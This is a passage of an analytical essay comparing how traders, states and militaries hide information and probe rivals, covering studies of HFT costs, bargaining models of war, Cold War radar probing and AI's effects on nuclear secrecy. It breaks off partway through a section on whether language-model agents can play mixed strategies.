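Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide, in *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* (2026), analyzed 11,724 large orders in European shares from May 2013. An order cost nearly 5 basis points more when the share of it that traded against aggressive HFTs was ten percentage points higher. It cost over 3 basis points less when the share that traded against passive HFTs, which wait for others to trade with them, was ten points higher. These are correlations, and the 5 basis points don't measure back-running, because an aggressive HFT that sells to a fund is not buying alongside it.

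Some brokers kept their computers in the exchange's own data center, a practice called colocation. When these brokers traded with their own money, the extra cost of meeting aggressive HFTs was less than half as large. Their customers benefited less. Among brokers that handled both kinds of order, customers' orders cost 9 basis points more than the broker's own similar orders. Sagade and colleagues suggest that brokers watch customers' orders less closely, or that customers choose their algorithms badly. The 9-basis-point gap is about five times the cost of regularity in Sağlam's data, so a fund may gain more from having its orders handled better than from disguising them better.

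Sagade and colleagues also survey earlier studies, which had mixed results. In Australia, some HFTs raised institutions' costs and others lowered them. On the London Stock Exchange, Brogaard and his coauthors found no causal effect of HFTs on institutions' costs.

The newest data come from Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where anyone can see the size and duration of a TWAP order placed through its built-in program. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compared 465,000 of these visible orders with 4.3 million unannounced ones from July 2025 to March 2026. Visible orders had moved the price about 9 basis points less by the time they finished, and more offers to trade with them appeared while they ran. Visibility may not explain all of this difference, because traders choose whether to be visible, and those with valuable information have good reason not to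 be. The unannounced orders were also not well hidden, because Hyperliquid publishes the account behind every trade.

### How much investors lose, and which ones

Sağlam provides the most direct estimate of what detection costs, somewhat less than 2 basis points for a noticeably more regular order. For the fund that wants a million shares at $50, that would be about $8,500, compared with a total price impact of roughly $125,000. Under the Canadian formula, the same fund would save about 3 basis points, or $15,000. Both figures extrapolate to an order much larger than most of those studied. They also measure different things, since the Canadian figure reflects a 21% cut in HFT orders and includes savings unrelated to detection. But both suggest that detection accounts for a modest part of what a large order costs.

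Even a modest part of trading costs can be worth a lot of effort to avoid. An asset manager that trades $10 billion of shares a year would save about $1.7 million if it could avoid a cost of 1.7 basis points on those trades.

The loss falls mainly on large orders that take a long time and reflect good research. Smaller investors may gain from detection. In Canada, most of them paid more once HFTs pulled back. Van Kervel and Menkveld suggest that competing HFTs might accept losses from trading against an order early on because this helps them find the long orders they can profit from later. In that case, small orders would get better prices at the expense of large ones. In the model in *Large orders in small markets* (Capponi, Menkveld and Zhang, 2025), market makers always gain from a large uninformed sale, but small investors gain only if the seller trades intensively enough.

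Institutions incurred all of these losses even after trying to protect themselves. In Sweden, the institutions' share of trading fell by about half after HFTs began to trade alongside them. Van Kervel and Menkveld take this as a sign that the institutions knew they had been detected. Slowing down presumably saved them money on the shares they bought, but the cost measures leave out any shares they gave up on because the price had moved too far.

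## Does peace between rivals depend on knowing each other's strength and intentions?

Unlike an investor and a back-runner, rival states need to agree on who gets what, because they may fight if they can't. Some political scientists see secrecy as a main reason such agreements fail. Others think certain secrets keep the peace, because a state is more likely to be attacked if its weapons are easy to find. These views are mostly about different secrets, so they conflict less than they seem to.

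### Why states that could make a deal go to war

Suppose two states, North and South, both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 in the war whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to either state. Any split that gives North between 40 and 60 leaves both better off than fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a range exists whenever war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither leader likes to gamble. If North wins with probability p, its share of a prize of 100 has to lie between

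100p − North's costs and 100p + South's costs

To explain why two states fought, one therefore has to say why they missed a deal that both would have preferred, not just what each had to gain.

Now suppose North has secretly raised its chance of winning to 80%. War is worth 70 to North, so it wants at least that much. South still believes the odds are even and offers at most 60, so they fight. Given the true odds, any split that gave North between 70 and 90 would have been better for both than war.

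If North tells South about its new strength, South has no reason to believe it, because if a mere statement could raise South's offer, North would make it whether or not it was true. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria because it thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japan could hardly correct the mistake, because Russia would have dismissed a boast, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

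Secret intentions can cause a war even if both sides agree about strength. Suppose everyone knows that the odds are even and that war would cost North 10. North thinks there is a 70% chance that South dreads war and would count its cost as 30, and a 30% chance that South would count it as only 10. If North demands 60, South accepts in either case. If North demands 80, South accepts if it dreads war and otherwise fights, which leaves North with 40. The higher demand earns North 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 on average, so North does better to demand 80 and run a 30% risk of war.

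North can't learn how South feels about war by asking, because a South that dreads war would still claim to be determined. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight, because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Three days before this warning, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that a state can convince a rival only by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilizing its troops, and that such actions can themselves cause war.

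North's hidden strength is a secret resource, and South's willingness to fight is a secret rule because it determines which demands South will reject. Neither example involves random choice. If North tossed a coin each week to choose between two equally good bases for its fleet, both states could still agree on who would probably win.

### States that choose to keep each other guessing

Fearon assumes that states start out with private information. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) asked why states would have it. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in military strength, and then bargain. Across a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

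A simpler example, in which only North can arm, shows why. North can secretly spend 12 on weapons that raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. South then makes a final offer, which North can either accept or reject and fight.

If South were sure that North would arm, it would offer 70. North could then not arm, take the 70 and save 12. If South were sure that North would not arm, it would offer only 40. North could then arm and fight, which is worth 70 − 12 = 58, more than the offer. Whatever South confidently expects, North gains by doing the opposite, much like the hider in matching pennies.

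In equilibrium both states use mixed strategies. North arms 60% of the time, and South makes the higher offer 60% of the time. War breaks out when North has armed and South makes the lower offer. This happens 24% of the time, even though both states are rational and neither starts with private information.

This complicates the idea that random choice under a public rule is harmless. South may know that North arms 60% of the time without knowing whether North is armed today. When a state randomizes how much it arms and hides the result, it creates a secret resource. Randomizing a submarine's patrol route does not, because the rival still knows how many submarines there are.

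### Hidden arming and preventive war

New weapons usually take time to build, and a rival that finds out may attack before they are ready. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, found that the threat of such an attack keeps the peace if everyone can see who is arming. If arming can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish its weapons before its rival can react, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

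Suppose the territory yields 100 in each of two periods, and South proposes the split each time. In the first period North can spend 12 on weapons that will raise its chance of winning to 80% in the second. South can stop the program only by attacking. Over the two periods, South gets

- 60 + 60 = 120 if North doesn't arm and there is no war
- 60 + 30 = 90 if North arms and South lets it
- 40 + 60 = 100 if South attacks in the first period

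South therefore attacks if it is sure that North is arming, and otherwise prefers peace. North gets 80 if it doesn't arm. If it arms, it gets 40 + 70 − 12 = 98 if South doesn't attack and 40 + 40 − 12 = 68 if South does. So when South is certain to notice, North doesn't arm and nobody fights.

Arming secretly gains North 18 if it works and loses 12 if South finds out. It is worth trying if the chance of detection is below 60%. But then South can't treat a lack of evidence as proof of innocence, and it sometimes attacks without any. The table applies the equations of Debs and Monteiro to this example:

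| Chance that South detects arming | How often North arms | Chance of preventive war | Share of those wars in which North had not armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 60% | 33% |
| 25% | 73% | 56% | 23% |
| 50% | 80% | 52% | 8% |
| 60% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

Better detection makes war less likely and mistaken wars rarer. It also makes North arm more often, until the chance of detection reaches 60% and North stops arming. North arms more because South attacks less often without evidence when its spies would probably have found some, which makes a secret program more tempting.

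The high chances of war come from the numbers chosen for the example and aren't an estimate for any real rivalry. South might also try paying North not to arm, which Debs and Monteiro considered in a version of the model where the two states face each other indefinitely. The payments give South a reason to attack, since a war would end both the threat and the need to pay. Peace can then fail even if both states care a great deal about the future.

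### Uncertain states that stay at peace

States are nearly always uncertain about their rivals, yet rarely go to war with them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more generally that if a state is truly uncertain whether a demand will lead to war, peace must also be possible, so uncertainty alone cannot explain why one crisis ended in war and another did not. When North demanded 80, for example, it got its way without a war 70% of the time. This objection limits what Fearon's argument can predict but doesn't refute it.

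Uncertainty can even make a state more cautious. As Russian troops gathered near its border in late 2021 and early 2022, Ukraine did not know whether to expect a coup attempt, a limited attack in the east or a full invasion, or how much the West would help. Its leaders chose not to mobilize fully, partly because they feared disrupting the economy and giving Russia a pretext. Their caution did not prevent the invasion and left many units out of position when it began.

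Full knowledge does not guarantee peace either. Fearon's second explanation for war is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose that whichever of North and South attacks first wins 65% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 65 − 10 = 55 to each of them. Neither will settle for less, but there is only 100 to divide, so no split can satisfy both. Even if they know everything about each other's weapons and intentions, at least one of them would break any agreement by attacking first.

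In Fearon's model, a stable split exists only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined costs of war. Here the first attacker's advantage is 65 − 35 = 30 and the costs add up to 20, so no stable split exists. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war by itself, but it narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other problems more dangerous.

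### Weapons that have to stay hidden

Nuclear weapons could give an enormous advantage to whichever side strikes first. If North could destroy all of South's missiles in one attack, it would escape retaliation, and South would have to worry about such an attack in every crisis. Nuclear powers guard against this with second-strike forces, weapons that can survive an attack and hit back. Some are on submarines that are hard to find at sea.

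Suppose South has four missile submarines on patrol, and North has an independent 50% chance of destroying each one before it can fire. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If North's chance against each submarine rises to 90%, South still has a 34% chance of keeping at least one, and a single submarine may carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. But the chances may not be independent, because a new tracking method that exposes one submarine could expose all four.

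The submarines deter North only if it knows they exist and can fire, but it must not know where they are. A fleet of known size on random patrol routes meets both conditions. This kind of randomness doesn't cause Fearon's problem, because North can still judge accurately how much damage a war would do.

### Deterrence by doubt

A weak state may also hope to deter its enemies by hiding its weakness. By the late 1990s Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction. When Saddam Hussein told his inner circle this, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models the choice facing a small power in Iraq's position.

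Doubt about whether an opponent has such weapons can deter an attack, because the attacker has to consider the worst case. Suppose a big power would gain 20 by attacking an unarmed opponent, but would lose an extra 100 if the opponent had the weapons. Leaving aside any harm the weapons might do in peacetime, the big power should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that they exist.

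Arms inspections would remove doubt about whether a small power is armed, but the big power can't commit to sparing an opponent that turns out to be unarmed. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power that expects full disclosure therefore always tries to get weapons. If it can leave its enemies unsure whether it is armed, it may decide it doesn't need them. When weapons are expensive, but not so expensive that the small power would never buy them, this uncertainty can reduce arming enough to make every type of big power better off without inspections.

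In the model, a small power might also hide weapons it has, because its opponent could take disclosure as a sign of a reckless leader who might pass them to terrorists. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and Baliga and Sjöström cite the view that an open declaration could bring sanctions or start a regional arms race.

If the big power can say what it wants before the small power decides whether to arm, it may demand inspections only when the result would affect whether it attacks. Doves won't attack in any case and hawks will, so both send reassuring messages in the hope that the small power won't arm. If hawks are too common, the small power suspects that a friendly message comes from a hawk and arms anyway.

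Ambiguity also leads to mistakes. A big power that would gain 40 from an attack will go ahead if it sees a 30% chance of weapons, even though proof of the weapons would have stopped it. Doubt therefore protects an unarmed state from reluctant attackers but fails to protect an armed state from keener ones. Baliga and Sjöström can't say in general which effect is larger. Their equations imply that an attack is at least as likely under ambiguity as under disclosure if the possible gains of attackers who are neither doves nor hawks are evenly spread. The small power arms less under ambiguity, so its enemies have less to fear. The model therefore gives more support to the idea that ambiguity can slow the spread of weapons than to the idea that it prevents attacks.

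Deterrence by doubt depends on a secret resource, so, unlike hidden submarines, it conflicts directly with Fearon's argument. Iraq's experience shows the danger of this strategy. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles of the weapons it had cited as a reason for war.

### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described another use of unpredictability, the "threat that leaves something to chance." A nuclear power can't credibly threaten to start a catastrophic war over a minor dispute, because the war would destroy it too. But it can credibly threaten to take a step that might start one by accident.

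Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war, and a disputed island is worth 50 to its defender and 15 to a challenger. The defender won't deliberately start a war over the island, but it might put its forces on alert, creating a 2% chance of accidental war. Each side's expected loss from that risk is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. This is less than the island is worth to the defender but more than it is worth to the challenger, so the defender is willing to accept the risk and the challenger backs down.

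Schelling's threat depends on chance, but it would fail if the defender kept it secret, because the challenger has to know about the risk to fear it. A state can also use the threat to prove its intentions. A defender that valued the island at only 10 would not accept an average loss of 20 to keep it, so running the risk is the kind of signal that Fearon thought a rival might believe. The danger has to be real, however, and it adds up over repeated crises. If the two sides go through ten of them, each with a 2% chance of war, the chance of at least one war is about 18%.

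### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

Better surveillance could reduce the uncertainty that leads to war in the models of Fearon and of Debs and Monteiro, but it could also expose the submarines and mobile missiles that deter a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out both sides of the debate over AI and nuclear weapons. Strategic stability here means that neither side feels pressure to start or escalate a war it doesn't want. Militaries have barely begun to use recent AI in their nuclear systems, so there is almost no direct evidence for either side of the debate.

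The worry is that AI could help states find their rivals' nuclear forces. Truck-mounted missiles survive by moving around, but drones could watch large areas for long periods, and algorithms could combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines, and AI could help plan searches and pick out faint signals. A state that feared for its second-strike force might then be tempted to use its weapons before it lost them.

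Skeptics reply that even after finding the launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once across a large country, send their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour can be 20 kilometers away in half an hour. Underwater drones have to be small and quiet, have little power and can't easily communicate. Even tracking British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. The defender would also be trying to hide its weapons. An attacker would need nearly everything to work the first time, and Horowitz thinks this would make most leaders hesitate.

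AI can also help the defender hide. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Edward Geist's view that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than surveillance. In that case, nuclear deterrence would survive because attackers could never be sure what they were looking at.

The skeptics have the stronger argument for now, but their position is less secure than their confidence about the oceans might suggest. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies improved faster than most experts assume, and AI progress has already exceeded one forecast he cites. In a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers expected on average that AI would be able to do mathematical research by itself in about 45 years. The earliest answers were about 15 years, but it took less than ten.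 Still, progress in mathematics doesn't increase an underwater drone's battery capacity or help its radio signals travel through seawater.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities. Horowitz expects the greatest danger at an early stage, when people trust AI more than it deserves. A government that wrongly thinks it can find every enemy submarine may take more risks in a crisis. If it wrongly thinks its own submarines are exposed, it may put its missiles on hair-trigger alert or let machines handle more of the decision to fire. Horowitz suggests that this temptation will be strongest for states that doubt their ability to retaliate, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, and weakest for those sure of it. If he is right, well-hidden second-strike forces protect against rash uses of AI as well as rash first strikes.

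### Decisions that rivals can't interpret

AI could also make a state's intentions harder to read. Lonergan points out that outsiders, and often the developers, can't easily tell how an AI model reached its answer. Developers also keep much of their training data secret. A state that used such a system to decide how to respond to an attack would be keeping its rule for responding secret, perhaps without meaning to.

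Lonergan argues that automation can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. A rival may take a threat more seriously if a machine will carry it out automatically. But deterrence also requires the rival to believe that it will be safe if it holds back, and it may doubt this if it thinks nobody can stop the machine. Speed has a similar drawback, because there is no time to call off a punishment that arrives within seconds. However, better AI predictions of an enemy's strength and intentions would support deterrence if they were reliable.

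Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, is more pessimistic. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons made war unlikely because they allow "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". Zatsepina argues that AI makes those calculations harder, above all between states that mean different things by deterrence. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as continuous pressure on an opponent, in peacetime and in war, through military and nonmilitary measures. An AI system built on Western assumptions might read a Russian warning as preparation for an attack, even if both countries' systems were working as designed.

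She acknowledges that other researchers expect AI to detect threats more accurately, help leaders practice for crises and assist with arms control. But she thinks these benefits require openness and trust that nuclear rivals don't have. Her argument is conceptual and rests on a reading of Russian doctrine, not on evidence of how any country's nuclear AI behaves. It does identify a problem that Fearon's model leaves out, since the states in his model may doubt each other's claims but always understand them.

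Governments may avoid much of this danger by keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions. Horowitz notes that American policy in 2022 required human involvement in every action critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control such weapons. He also thinks militaries have their own reasons for restraint, since they want weapons that work and commanders dislike giving up control. These commitments cover the decision to launch, but an AI system could still misread a rival's actions and mislead the people making that decision.

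### A race that both sides can see

The logic of preventive war may also apply to AI. Lonergan describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who worry that a state close to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could provoke its rivals into attacking first. Under their proposal, "mutually-assured AI malfunction", each power would hold back from trying to gain dominance because the others could sabotage the attempt.

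Under Debs and Monteiro's model, the proposal works only if states are likely to detect each other's secret programs. Lonergan doubts that rivals could agree on what to look for, because nobody can say exactly which capability would be decisive or how to recognize that a state is close to it. Data centers and power plants are hard to hide, but from the outside a building that trains a decisive new AI model may look much like one that runs a chatbot. In Debs and Monteiro's model, poor detection leads both to secret programs and to attacks on states that have none.

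Better detection might not be enough either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence and concludes that the inability to commit is the more serious problem. In the earlier example, South got 100 by attacking and only 90 by letting North grow stronger. North could promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

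Openness kept the peace in that example because North could give up its weapons program without losing anything. A state may be unwilling to give up advanced AI, which it also wants for its economy and for science. If it keeps developing AI openly, its rival knows exactly how much stronger it is becoming and may attack for that reason.

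## Whether military rivals face the same pressure to hide as traders

A rival can learn little about a military radar while it is switched off. During the Cold War, American aircraft, which the US Air Force called ferrets, flew along the Soviet border to provoke radar crews into switching on, much as a trading firm pings a dark pool to make a hidden buyer respond. According to The Space Review's *Robotic ravens*, they sometimes headed straight for the border and turned away at the last minute. The Air Force wanted to learn about the radars because its bombers would have to avoid or jam them in a nuclear war.

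The flights were frequent and dangerous. Two listening aircraft in Europe flew 97 missions in six months of 1957, according to Peterson's *Maybe You Had to Be There*, a declassified history from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. Soviet forces shot down 13 American reconnaissance aircraft between 1950 and 1964, starting with a Navy plane carrying ten people. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that flights along the border were legal, and that most of the aircraft lost on them were over international waters. After a loss in 1958, the Air Force suspended its listening flights to weigh the results against the risk. It resumed them after finding that they picked up far more than ground stations did.

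### Ghost aircraft and settings saved for war

The CIA found a way to probe Soviet radar without risking an aircrew. *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (Poteat, 2014) describes the system, which Poteat devised as a CIA engineer to learn how small an aircraft Soviet radar crews could detect. The equipment received a radar's signal, delayed it and sent it back, so that the screen showed an aircraft that didn't exist. NSA listeners then monitored Soviet communications to learn whether the radar crew had reported it. By varying the size of these "ghosts", the CIA could find the smallest one that the crews noticed.

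The Americans also ran similar tests with real aircraft. One dropped 5,000 feet over the Sea of Japan and climbed back, and the NSA heard Soviet crews report the change, which showed that the Soviets could measure altitude. Like the firms that placed exploratory orders in Chicago, the Americans knew exactly what they had sent, so they could tell what had caused the response.

Soviet crews could defeat satellites by switching off when one passed overhead, since they knew the schedule. Aircraft were harder to predict. A more lasting defense is the wartime reserve mode, a radar setting that crews don't use in peacetime so that rivals can't study it. *JP 3-13.1*, a now-replaced American military doctrine on electronic warfare, lists these modes alongside radios that change frequency and radars that vary their pulse rate. A radar can vary its pulses at random under a rule that everyone knows,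 whereas a reserve mode is a rule kept secret until war.

A fund can't protect its methods this way because it trades nearly every day, and an algorithm it never used would save it no money. A radar may provide most of its value in a single war, so its owner has more reason to hold back its best methods and can do so more easily. But a rival who doesn't know how good the defenses are may be more willing to attack.

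### Why a strong state might refuse to prove it

In Fearon's explanation of war, a strong state wants to prove its strength but can't easily convince its rival. Sometimes proof is easy, though. In 1862, during the American Civil War, Confederate officers told John Wilder, the Union commander at Munfordville, Kentucky, that an overwhelming force surrounded him. He asked to see it, and he surrendered after they let him ride along their lines and count the guns.

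Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that states often withhold proof of their strength because an uninformed enemy chooses a worse battle plan. In his model, war can break out even though a state can prove its strength without spending any resources.

Suppose North and South dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 5. North can attack by an obvious route or by a second one, and South can guard only one of them well. South thinks there is a 10% chance that North has secret equipment that makes the second route the better choice. The table shows North's chance of winning:

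| | South guards the obvious route | South guards the second route |
|---|---|---|
| North has the equipment and takes the second route | 80% | 40% |
| North lacks it and takes the obvious route | 20% | 40% |

If North reveals what it has, South will guard the right route. The two sides then make a deal and split the savings from not fighting, which gives North 40 if it has the equipment and 20 if it doesn't. If North keeps quiet and attacks, it may catch South guarding the wrong route. Hiding and fighting beats revealing when

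chance of surprise × gain from surprise > North's cost of war

In equilibrium, South guards the obvious route 75% of the time. For a North with the equipment, the left side is 0.75 × 40 = 30, far more than 5, so it always fights. For a North without it, the left side is 0.25 × 20 = 5, so it is indifferent, and it fights 22% of the time. War breaks out 30% of the time, and in two-thirds of those wars North lacks the equipment. These figures follow from Lindsey's payoffs but leave out the third, intermediate type of state in his model.

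South could keep the peace by offering North about 32.5 at the start. A weak North would accept, and a strong one would prove its strength and receive 40, so South would give up about 33 on average. It loses only 27.5 by taking its chances. If each side lost 9 by fighting, South would do better to make the offer, and if each lost 14, North would always do better to reveal its strength. Lindsey also finds that war is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable, because the informed state reveals what it has when surprise is worth very little, and the other side concedes enough to avoid war when it is worth a great deal.

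His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, but only 3,000 to 5,000 from a "left hook" through the desert to the west. Iraq knew roughly how many troops it faced and expected its enemy to negotiate after several thousand casualties. The United States could have shown Iraq that satellite navigation would guide its forces across the desert, since most of its receivers were models that anyone could buy. But Iraq would then have moved its troops to meet the attack.

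States can also gain from looking stronger than they are. In 1756 Britain feared a French invasion and kept too much of its fleet in the Channel, though the French had no troop transports there. France took the weakly defended island of Minorca instead. Lindsey chose both cases to illustrate his model, so they show that the motive exists but not how often it leads to war. He also cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968. In nearly three-quarters of them, the surprise was about where the attack would come.

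Like Lindsey's North, Yang and Zhu's investor gains by misleading her rivals. But if she reveals what she knows about a share, she loses her profit and gets nothing in return, whereas a state that reveals its strength can get a settlement and avoid war.

### What a probe costs

In the earlier example from Chicago, a probe cost a trading firm $7.50. A ferret flight needed an aircraft and a trained crew, who might not come back. Expensive or dangerous probes weaken the pressure to hide, because a rival who can make only a few of them learns slowly. Even so, the Americans flew nearly four missions a week with two aircraft in 1957, so the expense and danger clearly didn't deter them.

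The risk of probing also depends on how much the other side hides. Electronics (1964), a trade magazine, reported that American forces normally operated with every transmitter switched on, so Soviet ferrets could learn a lot from 100 miles offshore. Soviet crews kept their radars off, so the Americans had to provoke them into switching them on, which meant flying closer to Soviet fighters. Secrecy protected the radars but made the contest more dangerous for both sides. Drones, like the CIA's ghosts, put no crew at risk, and as probing becomes less risky, military rivals come under more of the pressure to hide that traders feel.

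### Rivals who know each other

A pinging firm doesn't usually know whose order it has found, and the fund doesn't know who is pinging. States, by contrast, have few serious rivals and can study them for decades. Peterson writes that the American intelligence map of the Soviet Union was mostly blank in 1945 and was probably the most annotated target map in the world by the late 1980s. A habit too faint to notice in one year may be obvious after 20, so being studied for longer increases the pressure to hide.

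It also gives the defender some remedies that a fund lacks. Moscow protested about American flights as early as 1947, and its fighters could attack the intruders. A fund can't protest to an anonymous firm or threaten it. These remedies reduce the need to hide, but apparently not by much, since the flights continued in the 1950s despite the protests and losses.

### A disaster for both sides

Trading against a large order is close to a zero-sum game. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, the predator gained exactly what the forced seller lost, so cooperating would have saved them nothing overall. Two states that cooperate can avoid the cost of a war, and in Lindsey's model North reveals its strength if that cost is high enough.

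A nuclear war would harm both sides far more than surprise could benefit either. Nuclear rivals therefore have much less reason than traders to hide their strength, though they still have to hide where their submarines are. In a border clash or a short naval battle, the harm may be small enough for the gain from surprise to outweigh it, and the pressure to hide is then much closer to a trader's.

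### One wrong inference

Trading firms can make money even if they are often wrong. The short-term traders in Korea were right only 56% of the time. A government would need much better odds to launch a first strike. Military rivals who need near certainty before they act will leave many patterns unexploited, which weakens the pressure to hide those patterns.

But a hiding state may also get only one chance, so the pressure to protect the few secrets its survival depends on is far stronger than in any market. A fund that trades in too regular a pattern loses a couple of hundredths of a percent and can change its algorithm the next day, whereas a navy whose submarines all become detectable may lose its ability to retaliate before it can build an alternative.

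Hiding and probing can also cause the accidental conflict that both sides fear. During the Cuban missile crisis, Poteat's team sent a ghost aircraft toward Cuba, and Cuban fighters took off to intercept it. One pilot radioed that he had it in sight and was about to fire, although nothing was there, and the team switched the ghost off. In 1964 the CIA considered flying a real aircraft across the Soviet Union at three times the speed of sound, but never did. The plane would have set off radars while satellites picked up their signals. The Space Review's account suggests that the flight could have started a nuclear war if Soviet commanders had mistaken the plane for a bomber.

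### How AI could shorten the life of secrets

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with American security officials and experts, examines whether AI will shorten the time states can keep secrets. It distinguishes technological secrets from social ones, which are facts about people, such as what ministers said about a war plan. Social secrets stay secret partly because human behavior is hard to predict, so a good enough AI system might work out roughly what the ministers said without a spy or a leak. The paper quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". An execution algorithm also gives a fund away through patterns in how it trades.

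Technological secrets are facts about the physical world that anyone clever enough could rediscover. British codebreakers invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outsiders published the same idea years later. AI can now do mathematical research by itself, so mathematical secrets look especially likely to be rediscovered.

Submarines are a harder case. As an illustration, not a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that ten years bring a century of progress. The last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines would then enter service facing sensors that its designers had not expected until 50 years after its retirement. AI is helping researchers look for superconductors that could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but as of February 2026 Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed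 breakthrough.

They also point out that AI could expose a rival's secrets while the AI's owner keeps its own progress hidden, because the work can happen inside a data center. A fund that rivals have detected can see prices moving against it. A state may get no such warning, and if it can't tell how much its rivals see, it will probably hide more than it needs to.

### More openness or more deception?

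In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state gives up its secret weapons program if detection is good enough, whereas in Yang and Zhu's, an investor responds to better detection by adding more noise. The results differ because the state can drop its program, while the investor still wants to trade. Better detection should therefore make states more open about things they can do without and more deceptive about things they have to keep doing, such as moving troops.

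The Cold War evidence fits this fairly well. In the 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range bombers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes disproved this within weeks, according to an analyst whom Peterson quotes, because bombers on an airfield are hard to hide. Radar crews had to keep operating, so they turned to tricks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* describes missile crews who sent false launch signals to fool attacking pilots, and who fired missiles in an aircraft's general direction and switched on their tracking radar only at the last moment.

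Armies already seem to be responding to AI in the same way. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's systems. An article in War on the Rocks suggested that militaries might add signs of fakery to their own genuine radio traffic. Like a wartime reserve mode, this would leave a rival without reliable examples from which to learn to tell real traffic from fake. Pruet and colleagues add that a side whose AI plans further ahead could set traps that the other side can't see in time, which would make deception easier and more common.

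Some of these tricks may be less useful than they sound. RAND, an American research institute, found that attacks that hide objects from AI are difficult to carry out because the attacker has to know so much about the system. Combining several kinds of sensor makes them harder still. But RAND also found that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective, and War on the Rocks reports that Ukraine confused Russian forces in 2022 with rudimentary decoys. So deception looks likely to grow even if its most sophisticated forms fail. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from markets because it is mostly training reports and expert judgment. Korajczyk and Murphy measured trading costs before and after the Canadian fee, but nobody has similarly measured how armies' behavior changed when their rivals' sensors improved.

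Deception about where weapons are can also hide how many there are. Suppose a state protects 50 mobile missile launchers with 200 decoys that look the same to every sensor. The state may only want to keep the real launchers from being hit, but a rival that counts 250 can't tell how many are real.

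## Whether AI delegates can be read, and whether they can act at random

An AI delegate can hide its next move only if its choices vary in a way that rivals can't foresee. Most AI agents today run on language models, which write text a word or part of a word at a time, drawing each piece at random from candidates with different probabilities. Experiments suggest that, despite this randomness, the models play mixed strategies badly without help.

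### Matching pennies with a large prize

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a lopsided version of matching pennies. Anyone can download three of them: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The other three were commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of these was its maker's strongest model.

One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom while the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Foster varied the base prize and the multiplier on Row's largest prize. With a base prize of $10 and the highest multiplier, eight, the payoffs are:

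| | Column picks Left | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row picks Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

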